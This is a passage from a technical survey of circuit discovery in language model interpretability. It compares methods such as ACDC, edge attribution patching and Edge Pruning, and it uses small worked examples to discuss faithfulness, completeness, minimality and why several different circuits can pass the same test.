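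Later studies found the same problem in other settings. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three heads that each read a rule, its condition and a fact, which the analysis treats as three separate sub-tasks. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them together. The resulting drop in performance is evidence that the head matters but doesn't identify what it does.

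In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) divided nodes further by splitting the weight matrices of heads and MLP blocks into pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. They then trained a mask to keep as few pieces as possible while staying close to the model's original predictions. On IOI, only a small subset of the directions in the name movers contributed meaningfully.

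Ahmad and colleagues take this as evidence that one head holds several overlapping functions. The result suggests that IOI uses only part of each head, but the directions it doesn't use may have no other function, and they found some directions hard to interpret. Their method also always produces perpendicular directions within a matrix. Features in superposition aren't all perpendicular, so these directions may not match features.

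The problem extends to whole circuits. If components were specialised, removing a task's own circuit should hurt that task much more than removing the circuit for a different task. Li and Subramani found an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points in accuracy when they selected nodes with one scoring method, and 5.4 points with another. In the model they examined closely, most of the shared components were MLP blocks, so the result is weaker evidence about attention heads. Still, a component circuit can be important for a task without being specific to it.

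### Can one definition include the other?

Nanda's glossary calls the term "circuit" fuzzy and describes a circuit as the part of a model that computes interpretable features from earlier features. Those features need not correspond to heads or MLP blocks. Under the component definition, researchers can identify a circuit without showing that its components correspond to features.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, the organisation where Wang and colleagues did much of their work, thinks this contrast is slightly misleading. His argument is that a researcher may rewrite the model in an equivalent form before drawing the graph. If one direction in an MLP block's output seems important, the researcher can replace the block with two nodes, one for the output along that direction and one for everything else:

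MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

Suppose the block writes (4, 2) and the direction of interest is (0.6, 0.8). The part along that direction is (2.4, 3.2) and the remainder is (1.6, −1.2). They add up to (4, 2), so every later component receives the same input as before. But the graph now has a node for the proposed feature, and a researcher can ablate either part separately. If the feature is what matters for the task, ablating the remainder should have little effect on performance.

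The definition seems to allow circuits made of features. "A subgraph responsible for some behaviour" doesn't require the nodes to be whole heads or blocks, and Wang and colleagues listed neurons among the possible nodes. A circuit of features is a subgraph of a rewritten model, with extra nodes for whatever the features leave out.

However, the argument doesn't help researchers find the features, because the equation holds for any choice of f. The same output also splits exactly along (1, 0), into (4, 0) and (0, 2), and each choice of direction gives a different graph of the same model. Ablation can favour one split over another, but only for a particular task and set of prompts. Once rewriting is allowed, researchers also lose the main advantage of component nodes, which is that the architecture determines the list of nodes.

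## How a task-relevant subgraph is selected and scored

Wang and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph responsible for a behaviour, but "responsible" has no exact meaning until someone chooses a procedure for finding the subgraph and a score for judging it. In one comparison, the choice of method influenced the circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods to extract circuits of heads and MLP blocks from five models. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard similarity (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either) of 0.23. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

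### Removing edges one at a time

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through many patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The analyst supplies a graph, prompts that elicit the behaviour, a corrupted partner for each prompt, and a threshold τ. ACDC measures damage by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token t:

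D(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If the model gives two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the circuit gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.037.

Let D(H) be the average divergence between the full model's predictions and those of a subgraph H, when every edge outside H carries its value from the corrupted prompt. ACDC works as follows:

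1. Start with H as the whole graph.
2. Visit the nodes in order, from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, try removing each incoming edge e in turn. Remove it permanently if D(H without e) − D(H) < τ, and otherwise put it back.
4. Return whatever remains of H.

The small graph from the first section (A = x + 3, B = 2x, C = ReLU(A + B − 4), y = B + C) is easy to prune by hand. As before, the clean input x = 2 gives y = 9, and the corrupted input x = 0 gives A = 3 and zero for the rest. Since y is a single number, its distance from 9 can stand in for the KL divergence. With τ = 3.5, the run goes like this:

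| Edge | Output without it | Distance from 9 | Increase in distance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to y | 4 | 5 | 5 | Keep |
| B to y | 5 | 4 | 4 | Keep |
| B to C | 5 | 4 | 4 | Keep |
| A to C | 7 | 2 | 2 | Remove |
| x to B | 0 | 9 | 7 | Keep |
| x to A | 7 | 2 | 0 | Remove |

The result is a circuit of four edges with an output of 7.

If the algorithm tests A to C before B to C, removing A to C still changes the output by 2. Removing B to C then changes it by 3 instead of 4, because the ReLU stops C from falling below zero. Both changes are under the threshold, so the algorithm removes both edges. C now has no inputs in the circuit, which leaves only the chain from x through B to y, with an output of 4. The graph, inputs, metric and threshold are the same in both runs.

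Conmy and colleagues saw the order in which ACDC visits heads affect their results in one case. By default, ACDC goes from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, although heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes runs on IOI that shuffled this order. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

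The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but small increases can add up. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on Pythia, a family of open language models. For the 410-million-parameter model, they set the threshold τ to about 0.00025, and the finished circuit had a divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times τ.

ACDC can still find sensible circuits. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. Its main practical drawback is that it is slow, because it has to test every edge separately, and a model with 13 billion parameters can have nearly four million edges.

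### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids these separate tests by using gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as some value inside the network changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated the effect of corrupting the edge from u to v as

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of a loss L with respect to the input of v, computed on the clean prompt. Scoring all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The analyst then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

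The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly. This holds for every edge in the small graph when the clean input is x = 2. For example, corrupting the edge from A to C changes A's contribution to C by −2, and y changes by the same amount as C's input, so the estimate of −2 is correct.

The estimate fails if the two inputs swap roles. At x = 0 the ReLU in C is off, so the gradient through C is zero, and EAP scores the edges A to C and B to C as zero. Patching them would raise the output by 1 and 3, respectively.

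Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by averaging the gradient over m inputs on the line between the corrupted input x′ and the clean input x. They called the method EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

With m = 5 in the swapped example, the inputs are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The ReLU is on for the first four, so the average gradient is 0.8. The scores are 1.6 for A to C and 3.2 for B to C, fairly close to the true effects of 1 and 3.

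The difference also appears in real models. On a Python documentation completion task, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variance in the real patching effects. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the real effects on all six, and EAP's correlation was always lower. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block too low.

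EAP also can't use KL divergence as its loss. The model's divergence from itself on the clean prompt is zero, which is the minimum, so every gradient is zero. EAP-IG avoids this by also taking gradients at blended inputs.

After scoring the edges, the analyst still has to choose which to keep. The k highest-scoring edges may include some that aren't on any path from input to output, so Hanna and colleagues built their circuits by greedy search and deleted any node left without inputs or outputs. They also ranked edges by absolute score. Ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better, but it would drop edges that lower performance, such as the negative name movers' edges in IOI. The analyst therefore has to decide whether a relevant edge must help with the task or can affect it either way.

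### Learning which edges to keep

EAP scores each edge while all the others are intact, and ACDC never goes back on a removal. A third approach considers all the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, froze the model's weights and gave each edge from j to i a trainable mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. Node i then receives

Σⱼ (zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ)

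where yⱼ is node j's output in the current run and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 0.5 on the edge from A to C in the small graph would send 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 = 4, giving an output of 8. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, the analyst rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

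On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Bhaskar and colleagues also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, where circuits with less than 0.04% of the edges matched the model's performance on a logic task.

DiscoGP, which Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, can learn masks for individual weights as well as edges. Each mask has a trainable number l. At every training step the method computes s = σ((l + noise)/T), where σ squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1 and T is a constant. The mask is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A masked edge or weight contributes nothing, so no corrupted prompt is needed. The training loss has three terms:

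L = L_faith + λ_c L_complete + λ_s L_sparse

The first term is low when the subgraph gives a high probability to the answer the full model would choose. The second is low when the rest of the model, without the subgraph, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The third is the average of σ(l), which falls as more masks close. The analyst picks the constants λ_c and λ_s, which set how much smaller a subgraph must be to justify a loss of accuracy, so the definition of the circuit depends partly on the analyst's choice.

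*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2026) puts masks on nodes of several sizes at once, from whole blocks to single neurons. The optimisation also determines the size of the nodes, guided by a separate penalty for each size.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit: it should perform the task as well as the model does (faithfulness), contain everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and be as small as possible (minimality). Researchers have since measured each in several ways.

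For faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues used

(m − b′)/(b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the task, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on corrupted prompts. The four-edge circuit from the ACDC example has a faithfulness of (7 − 0)/(9 − 0) = 0.78. Other researchers use the average KL divergence, where lower is better, or accuracy.

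These measures can disagree. A circuit that gives the right name a probability of 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49 has perfect accuracy on a choice between the two, even if the full model gives 0.99 and 0.01. Averages can also hide failures on individual inputs. A circuit that scores 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half has a perfect average of 1. Bayat Makou and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues with pointing out this problem.

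Completeness is harder to measure. Let F(C∖K) be the score of circuit C after also removing some of its parts, K, and F(M∖K) the full model's score after removing the same parts. Wang and colleagues wanted

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every subset K of the circuit. The subsets matter because a circuit without the backup name movers could still match the intact model. But a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers sample them. Yu and colleagues consider the resulting estimate unreliable.

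They removed the whole circuit instead and checked whether the rest of the model could still do the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this test necessity, and write it as the accuracy of E∖C, where E is the set of all edges and C is the set of edges in the circuit. A circuit passes if accuracy falls to chance. This takes much less computation, but it is a weaker test. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on IOI, where guessing gives 50%, removing ACDC's circuit lowered accuracy to 50.6%, but the circuit by itself reached only 51.6%. It evidently contained something the model needed, but not enough to do the task.

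Removing almost any large part of a model does some harm, so Li and Subramani compared the circuit with a random set of parts of the same size and mix of types, drawn from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

On a Boolean logic task, this value was low even though the circuits for individual prompts shared most of their components. A component can therefore appear in many of the circuits for a task without being especially important to it.

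Minimality is usually just |C|/|E|, the share of edges kept. It is 4/6 for the four-edge circuit.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Even with the metric fixed, a circuit can be run in two ways. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal values. In source-level evaluation, a node that sends at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the algorithm did not select.

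One circuit contains every edge of the small graph except B to C. At the edge level, C receives 5 from A and the corrupted value 0 from B, so C = 1, y = 4 + 1 = 5, and faithfulness is 0.56. At the source level, the evaluation restores the edge from B to C because B also has a selected edge to y. Every edge then carries its normal value, so y = 9 and faithfulness is 1.

Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies evaluate whole components or source nodes. In their experiments, this gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level evaluation. Source-level evaluation is reasonable for claiming that certain heads are enough for a task, but it can't support a claim about which connections between them matter.

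### Sheaves: subgraphs that work alone

ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning normally fill in missing edges with values from a corrupted prompt, so the circuit they select depends on those values. Setting the missing edges to zero instead lowers the four-edge circuit's output from 7 to 4, because C no longer receives the constant 3 that A supplies on every input.

Yu and colleagues argue that a circuit should work without help from the replacement values. They measured the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted values on each edge, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. For IOI the average was 0.996, compared with 0.597 when the corrupted prompt was an unrelated sentence. They conclude that the replacement values contain a lot of information about the task.

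The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. A good corrupted prompt differs from the clean one in only one detail, so its activations should be very similar to the clean ones. The small remaining difference may hold all the information that decides between the two names. The similarity does show that the circuit receives a lot of context, such as the grammar of the sentence, from outside itself.

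In a later version of the work, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) used "sheaf" for a self-contained unit of edges and weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* applies the term to edges alone, defining a sheaf as a subgraph that contributes causally to the task and can perform it when every other edge is set to zero.

A sheaf has to work without information from the rest of the model, which a circuit may use, but the usual test of a sheaf's output is more lenient. For IOI, a sheaf only has to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, whereas an algorithm that uses KL divergence selects edges to match the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Setting the other edges to zero can itself disrupt the model's computation, as Li and Janson found. An ordinary circuit explains why the model's output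 differs between two similar prompts, while a sheaf shows which edges can produce the answer when nothing else is running.

### What the analyst decides

Before any of these algorithms can run, the analyst has to make several choices that affect the outcome.

The choice of dataset affects which circuit is found. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that changing only the names in IOI prompts changed the circuits that EAP found, and that the overlap between these circuits fell as they grew. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that found high variance between inputs in gradient-based attribution scores. Averaging over many prompts helps, but it hides this variation. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. With EAP-IG, the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits made up a median of 88.6% of each circuit,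 while those that appeared in all of them made up an average of only 38.5%. Bhaskar and colleagues used separate test sets because, they note, earlier studies often risked overfitting by testing a circuit on the same prompts used to find it.

The choice of corruption can matter even more. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so they knew the correct circuits. ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, at any threshold above zero. This doesn't show that zeros are better in general, because the correct circuits here may include constant signals, as in Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer, and corrupted inputs can't reveal those.

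The metric determines which kinds of components an algorithm can find. ACDC missed the negative name movers when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, because removing those heads improves the score. It recovered them with KL divergence, but only at very small thresholds. The metric also affects how stable the results are. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Edge Pruning found different IOI circuits from different random starts. The two least similar circuits had an edge overlap of 0.34 when the method used KL divergence, and 0.064 when it used a loss based only on the correct answer.

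No theory determines where the threshold should be set. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001 for each model, discarded any value for which another gave a circuit that was both smaller and more faithful, and chose from the rest. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so a reported size such as "3% of the edges" depends heavily on the threshold.

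Finally, the analyst decides whether to treat token positions separately, as Wang and colleagues did. Automated methods more commonly make one decision per edge for all positions, so the circuit keeps an edge at every position even if it matters at only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues took this approach, and caution that their findings don't cover differences between positions.

### How the methods compare

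How the methods rank depends on the test. Syed and colleagues measured how well each method recovered circuits that people had found by hand, and EAP did better than ACDC overall. But circuits found by hand may contain mistakes, and Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits that overlapped heavily with them could still be unfaithful.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few components. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs has the highest average score on it, and that other attribution methods do nearly as well.

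Their own 2026 experiments suggest the opposite. They compared circuits of the same size in Pythia models with more than 160 million parameters, on a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. ACDC's circuits retained 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's retained only 2% to 15%. The researchers suggest that picking the top-scoring edges can leave disconnected pieces. If so, EAP-IG's weakness may come more from how it selects edges than from how it scores them, and a greedy search like Hanna and colleagues' might reduce it.

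DiscoGP's advantage over ACDC also depends on the test. Yu and colleagues selected ACDC's edges using corrupted values but evaluated them with zeros, and its IOI circuit performed at chance. DiscoGP trains with zeros, and its circuits reached 100% accuracy with a similar number of edges. When *All Circuits Lead to Rome* also used zeros to select ACDC's edges, accuracy reached 87.5%, but the circuits needed 6.8% of the edges, compared with 3% or less for DiscoGP. So DiscoGP seems better at finding small sheaves, though by less than the first comparison suggests.

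### No criterion asks for a single answer

All these methods return one subgraph per run, but this doesn't show that the task has only one circuit, because the formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality allow different subgraphs to have the same scores. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness. They expect a circuit that is also complete to be "relatively unique", but they don't prove it, and they describe completeness as difficult to test.

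Even in the small graph, two subgraphs tie. The first has every edge except B to C, and the second has every edge except B to y. With corrupted values on the missing edge, both have an output of 5 and a faithfulness of 0.56. Both contain five of the six edges, and removing either subgraph takes the output to 0. They also have the same largest gap, 4, on Wang and colleagues' test of completeness. An analyst who considers 0.5 faithful enough would have to accept both, although B's effect on the output bypasses C in the first and passes only through C in the second.

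## Why several subgraphs can pass the same test

Non-uniqueness means that two or more different circuits meet the same criteria for the same behaviour, as the two tied subgraphs in the small graph do. This is related to identifiability in statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. If an experiment measures only the sum of two whole numbers, and the sum is 5, repeating it won't show whether the numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Similarly, a circuit is identifiable if only one subgraph passes the test for a given model, task, ablation and pass mark. If several pass, more prompts of the same kind won't narrow them down to one.

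### An output that needs only one of two inputs

Let A and B be two components that each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Conmy and colleagues point out that a ReLU can combine them into an OR, with y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). The similar formula y = ReLU(A + B − 1) gives an AND. Here is the output of each when the components outside the circuit take their corrupted value of 0:

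| Components in the circuit | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For the AND, only the circuit with both components passes. For the OR, A alone has a perfect faithfulness of 1, and so does B alone. A pruning algorithm such as ACDC keeps whichever component it tests last. If it tests A first, the output stays at 1 without A, so it removes A. Removing B would then take the output to 0, so it keeps B.

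Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads feed an OR gate. ACDC kept only one of the heads. A gradient-based method missed both because the ReLU that implements the gate is off when both heads output 1, so no gradient reaches them.

Denoising can reveal components that noising misses. Heimersheim and Nanda note that noising only one input of an OR gate does nothing, while denoising either one restores the output, so denoising finds both. For an AND gate, noising finds both inputs because the output needs each of them, and denoising only one does nothing.

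*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes whole circuits in terms of these two gates and a third, the ADDER, whose inputs each contribute part of a sum. According to its analysis, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input of each AND and ADDER, but only one input of each OR, which can be any of them. A model with ten separate two-input ORs would therefore have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits.

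Completeness also requires that removing the circuit destroy performance. Under this requirement, only the circuit with both A and B passes for the OR, because if just one is removed, the other still produces a 1. The removal test alone has the opposite weakness. Chen and colleagues show that it requires only one input from each AND, because removing either input breaks the AND.

Applying both tests gives a single circuit for the OR and for the AND, but not for every gate. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three components A, B and C are on. Any pair is faithful, and removing any pair leaves only one component, which isn't enough, so all three pairs pass both tests.

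Wang and colleagues' stricter form of completeness compares the circuit and the model after removing the same parts from each. It would reject all three circuits. For example, without A, the circuit of A and B fails, while the model still works through B and C. Only the larger circuit that combines all three components passes, so the test leaves a single answer here, but that circuit is no longer minimal.

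### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, using a toy network with two binary inputs and six components. The network combines the components by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = 0

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit passes if it also outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs. Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 pass, and the number that count as minimal depends on the definition:

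| Kind of minimality | Requirement besides passing | Circuits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | 16 | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 8 | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 5 | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | 1 | v₁ |

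This network has one minimal circuit or sixteen, depending on which row a researcher adopts. Its unique smallest circuit is v₁, but it also has four two-component circuits that don't contain v₁.

Greedy pruning would not reveal any of this. When the search starts from the whole network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output, so it can remove only v₆. It returns the same five components whatever order it tests them in, even though one component is enough. Getting the same circuit on every run is therefore weak evidence that there is only one.

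The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a circuit, as when v₁ passes the test alone but fails once v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding parts to a passing circuit never makes it fail. They prove that greedy pruning always reaches a subset-minimal circuit when the test is monotonic. Tests on transformers aren't necessarily monotonic, because some components, such as the negative name movers, reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

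They also give conditions that make a test monotonic. Roughly, the circuit must stay close to the model for every combination of values that the removed parts could take, rather than for one chosen replacement. This already covers the case where a part is added back with its true value. For a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, certifying this condition took about 12 minutes per circuit, compared with a fraction of a second for ordinary zero or mean ablation.

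A monotonic test doesn't guarantee a single answer, because the OR passes that condition and still has two circuits. It does allow a simple check:

1. Remove each part of the full model on its own, and collect the parts whose removal makes the model fail. Every passing circuit must contain all of them.
2. Test the collected parts as a circuit. If they pass, they are the only subset-minimal circuit. If they fail, there are at least two.

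For the AND, the collection is A and B, which passes. For the OR it is empty, which fails.

Monotonicity also limits how different two circuits can be. If removing one circuit makes the model fail, every other passing circuit must share at least one part with it. Otherwise, that other circuit would remain intact and keep the model working. This limit does not hold in the XOR network, which is not monotone. The circuit v₁ and the circuit of v₂ and v₄ share no parts, and each outputs x₂, but removing either one from the network leaves an output that is always 0. Two separate circuits can therefore both be sufficient and necessary if other parts of the network can interfere with them.

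### Trained networks small enough to search completely

These gates are built by hand, and training might produce nothing like them. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a second 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that bears on this. Méloux and colleagues trained toy networks on Boolean functions and listed every candidate explanation, so no search algorithm could have missed or favoured any of them. They found non-uniqueness at three levels:

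- Several circuits in one network met the usual criteria.
- A single circuit had several valid interpretations.
- Several causal alignments held for the same network.

An interpretation assigns a meaning to each node of a circuit. A circuit can have several interpretations because a neuron outputs a number, and the reader has to decide which numbers count as "true". Suppose a neuron outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. With a cut-off of 0.5 it computes OR, and with a cut-off of 1.5 it computes AND.

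In causal alignment, the researcher first proposes an algorithm, then looks for places in the network that behave like its intermediate variables. To test a match, they patch in the value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* questions how far these results apply to language models, because the networks and tasks are simple and the circuits aren't subgraphs of a residual stream. Those are fair reasons not to extend them to GPT-2, but the results still show that the usual criteria can fail to pick out one explanation, even when the researcher has tested them all.

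*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines when this happens. Its experiments also used small multilayer perceptrons trained on Boolean tasks, and varied the training method, hidden layer size and task complexity.

Methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. They included L1 regularisation, which penalises the total size of the weights and tends to push many of them to zero, and orthogonalisation, which pushes weight vectors towards being perpendicular. Such methods evidently don't remove duplicate routes reliably.

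Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Part of such an increase can come from combinatorics alone. Unless the researcher counts only minimal circuits, a neuron that contributes nothing doubles the number of passing subsets. In the XOR network, for example, v₆ raises the number from 8 to 16.

Task complexity was a strong predictor. As tasks became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits. The number of circuits can thus rise as the number of pathways falls, so a network with many passing subgraphs doesn't necessarily do the task in many different ways.

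### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed redundancy in language models as compensation for damage. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit, for example, are mostly idle until someone ablates the main name movers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a more general version of this response, in which ablating an important attention head or layer causes another component to make up for some of the loss.

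Compensation of this kind differs from two routes that both work all the time, but the usual experiments can't always tell them apart. Consider two small networks whose input x is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

- In the network with parallel routes, A = x, B = x and y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B).
- In the network with a backup, A = x, C = ReLU(x − A) and y = A + C.

Suppose one network has components A and B, and another has A and C. Both networks output 1 on the clean prompt. Each still outputs 1 if a researcher sets either one of its components to zero, but outputs 0 if the researcher sets both to zero. A test based on the output alone would find two one-component circuits in each network.

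The two networks differ before any damage. With parallel routes, B already carries a 1, whereas in the network with a backup, C is 0 and turns on only when A is removed. The circuit consisting of C correctly describes what the network can do after damage, but it is a poor account of how the undamaged network got its answer.

Compensation can also hide a component's importance. Ablating A leaves the output at 1 in both networks, so a researcher who removes one component at a time would conclude that A doesn't matter, even though A supplies the whole output in the network that has a backup.

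*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that the circuits it describes are of the parallel kind, already present and active during normal operation. Showing that a subgraph performs the task with everything else set to zero does not establish this, because C would pass the same test. The claim also needs evidence from running the network intact, such as a measurement of what each route contributes.

### Why many sets of parts add up to the same output

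An OR requires a particular arrangement of parts, but more generally, several circuits can pass the same test when their components' contributions add up. Suppose ten components each contribute 0.1 to an output of 1, and the researcher accepts any circuit that reaches 0.8. Any eight of the ten are enough, so 45 different circuits of the same size pass.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* turns this idea into a theorem about transformers. It rests on three assumptions:

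- Each part of the model adds a vector to the residual stream, and pruning deletes that vector. The proof leaves out layer normalisation.
- On the task's prompts, these additions affect the output almost linearly. A circuit's output is then a fixed vector plus the sum of the contributions of the parts it keeps, with a small error.
- The full model's top answer leads the next one by at least some margin γ, and a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than γ/2.

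The proof then counts. Suppose a researcher records D output values, for example one logit difference for each of D prompts. Each part of the model has a list of D contributions, and a circuit's effect is the sum of the lists of its parts. If no single contribution is larger than B, a circuit with s parts has a total between −sB and sB for every value. Dividing that range into steps of size δ gives a grid with at most

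(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

cells, where the brackets mean rounding up. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall in the same cell, and their outputs then differ by at most δ on every recorded value. This is the pigeonhole principle. When the cells are crowded enough, some cell must also contain two circuits with few parts in common.

Two subgraphs with no parts in common can produce the same logit differences. For example, if four parts contribute (2, 1), (1, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3) to the logit differences on two prompts, the first two parts add up to (3, 3), and so do the last two.

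With realistic numbers for GPT-2 small, the theorem guarantees a match on 15 prompts but not on 16. The proof treats each head and each MLP block as one removable part, so the model has 12 × 13 = 156 parts, and there are about 8 × 10²⁴ ways to keep 20 of them. If each contribution is at most one logit and the steps are one logit wide, each recorded value has 41 possible cells. Fifteen values give about 1.6 × 10²⁴ cells, which is fewer than the number of circuits, but sixteen give about 6 × 10²⁵, which is more. Guaranteeing a match between circuits with little overlap requires more circuits per cell.

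That is a worst case, however. The same part tends to make similar contributions on similar prompts, so near-matches should be much more common than the bound implies. A graph that treats every edge separately also has many more subsets.

Circuits with slightly different outputs can have the same accuracy because accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher logit. If the full model gives the right name a logit of 8 and the wrong one a logit of 2, changing each by less than 3 can't reverse their order, so every circuit within that range gives the same answer. KL divergence also measures changes in the output probabilities that leave the answer the same, which fits the greater overlap between Edge Pruning's circuits under that measure.

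Two circuits in the same cell agree with each other, but both could differ from the full model in the same way. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the circuits' logits are close to the full model's. The counting argument therefore makes it plausible that a good circuit has many near-equivalents, but only experiments can show that good circuits with little overlap exist.

The proof applies to any parts whose contributions add up, not just heads or MLP blocks, as long as the output responds almost linearly and there are more subsets than distinguishable outputs. Features in a transformer also add vectors to the residual stream, and there are usually far more features than components, so using features instead doesn't by itself avoid the problem. Sparsity might reduce it, because most features are inactive on any one prompt and contribute nothing, which leaves fewer parts to choose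 from.

The paper attributes non-uniqueness to "linear superposition in high-dimensional representations", but its proof uses only the fact that contributions add. It doesn't use superposition in the sense of a layer with more features than neurons. Extra output dimensions make collisions harder to guarantee, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, D.

### Unstable searches, minimal circuits and working pathways

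When two runs return different circuits, the cause may lie in the search, in the criteria or in the model itself.

An unstable search can return different subgraphs even if one is clearly best. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that greedy pruning must choose among edges that are each dispensable, and small differences in the prompts can change which it chooses. Sampling error adds to the instability when several candidates score near the pass mark. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured how often at least one set of attention heads appears to pass when none really does. With the pass mark half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, this happened 38% of the time on 100 prompts and 16% of the time on 2,000.

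An exhaustive search removes the first problem, so if several subgraphs still pass, the reason lies in the criteria and the model. He et al. ran such a search on IOI in GPT-2 small and in five models with the same architecture, trained from different seeds. They tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in each model. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt in which the other name was repeated. A subset passed if the model then switched to the other prompt's answer in more than 90% of 2,048 cases.

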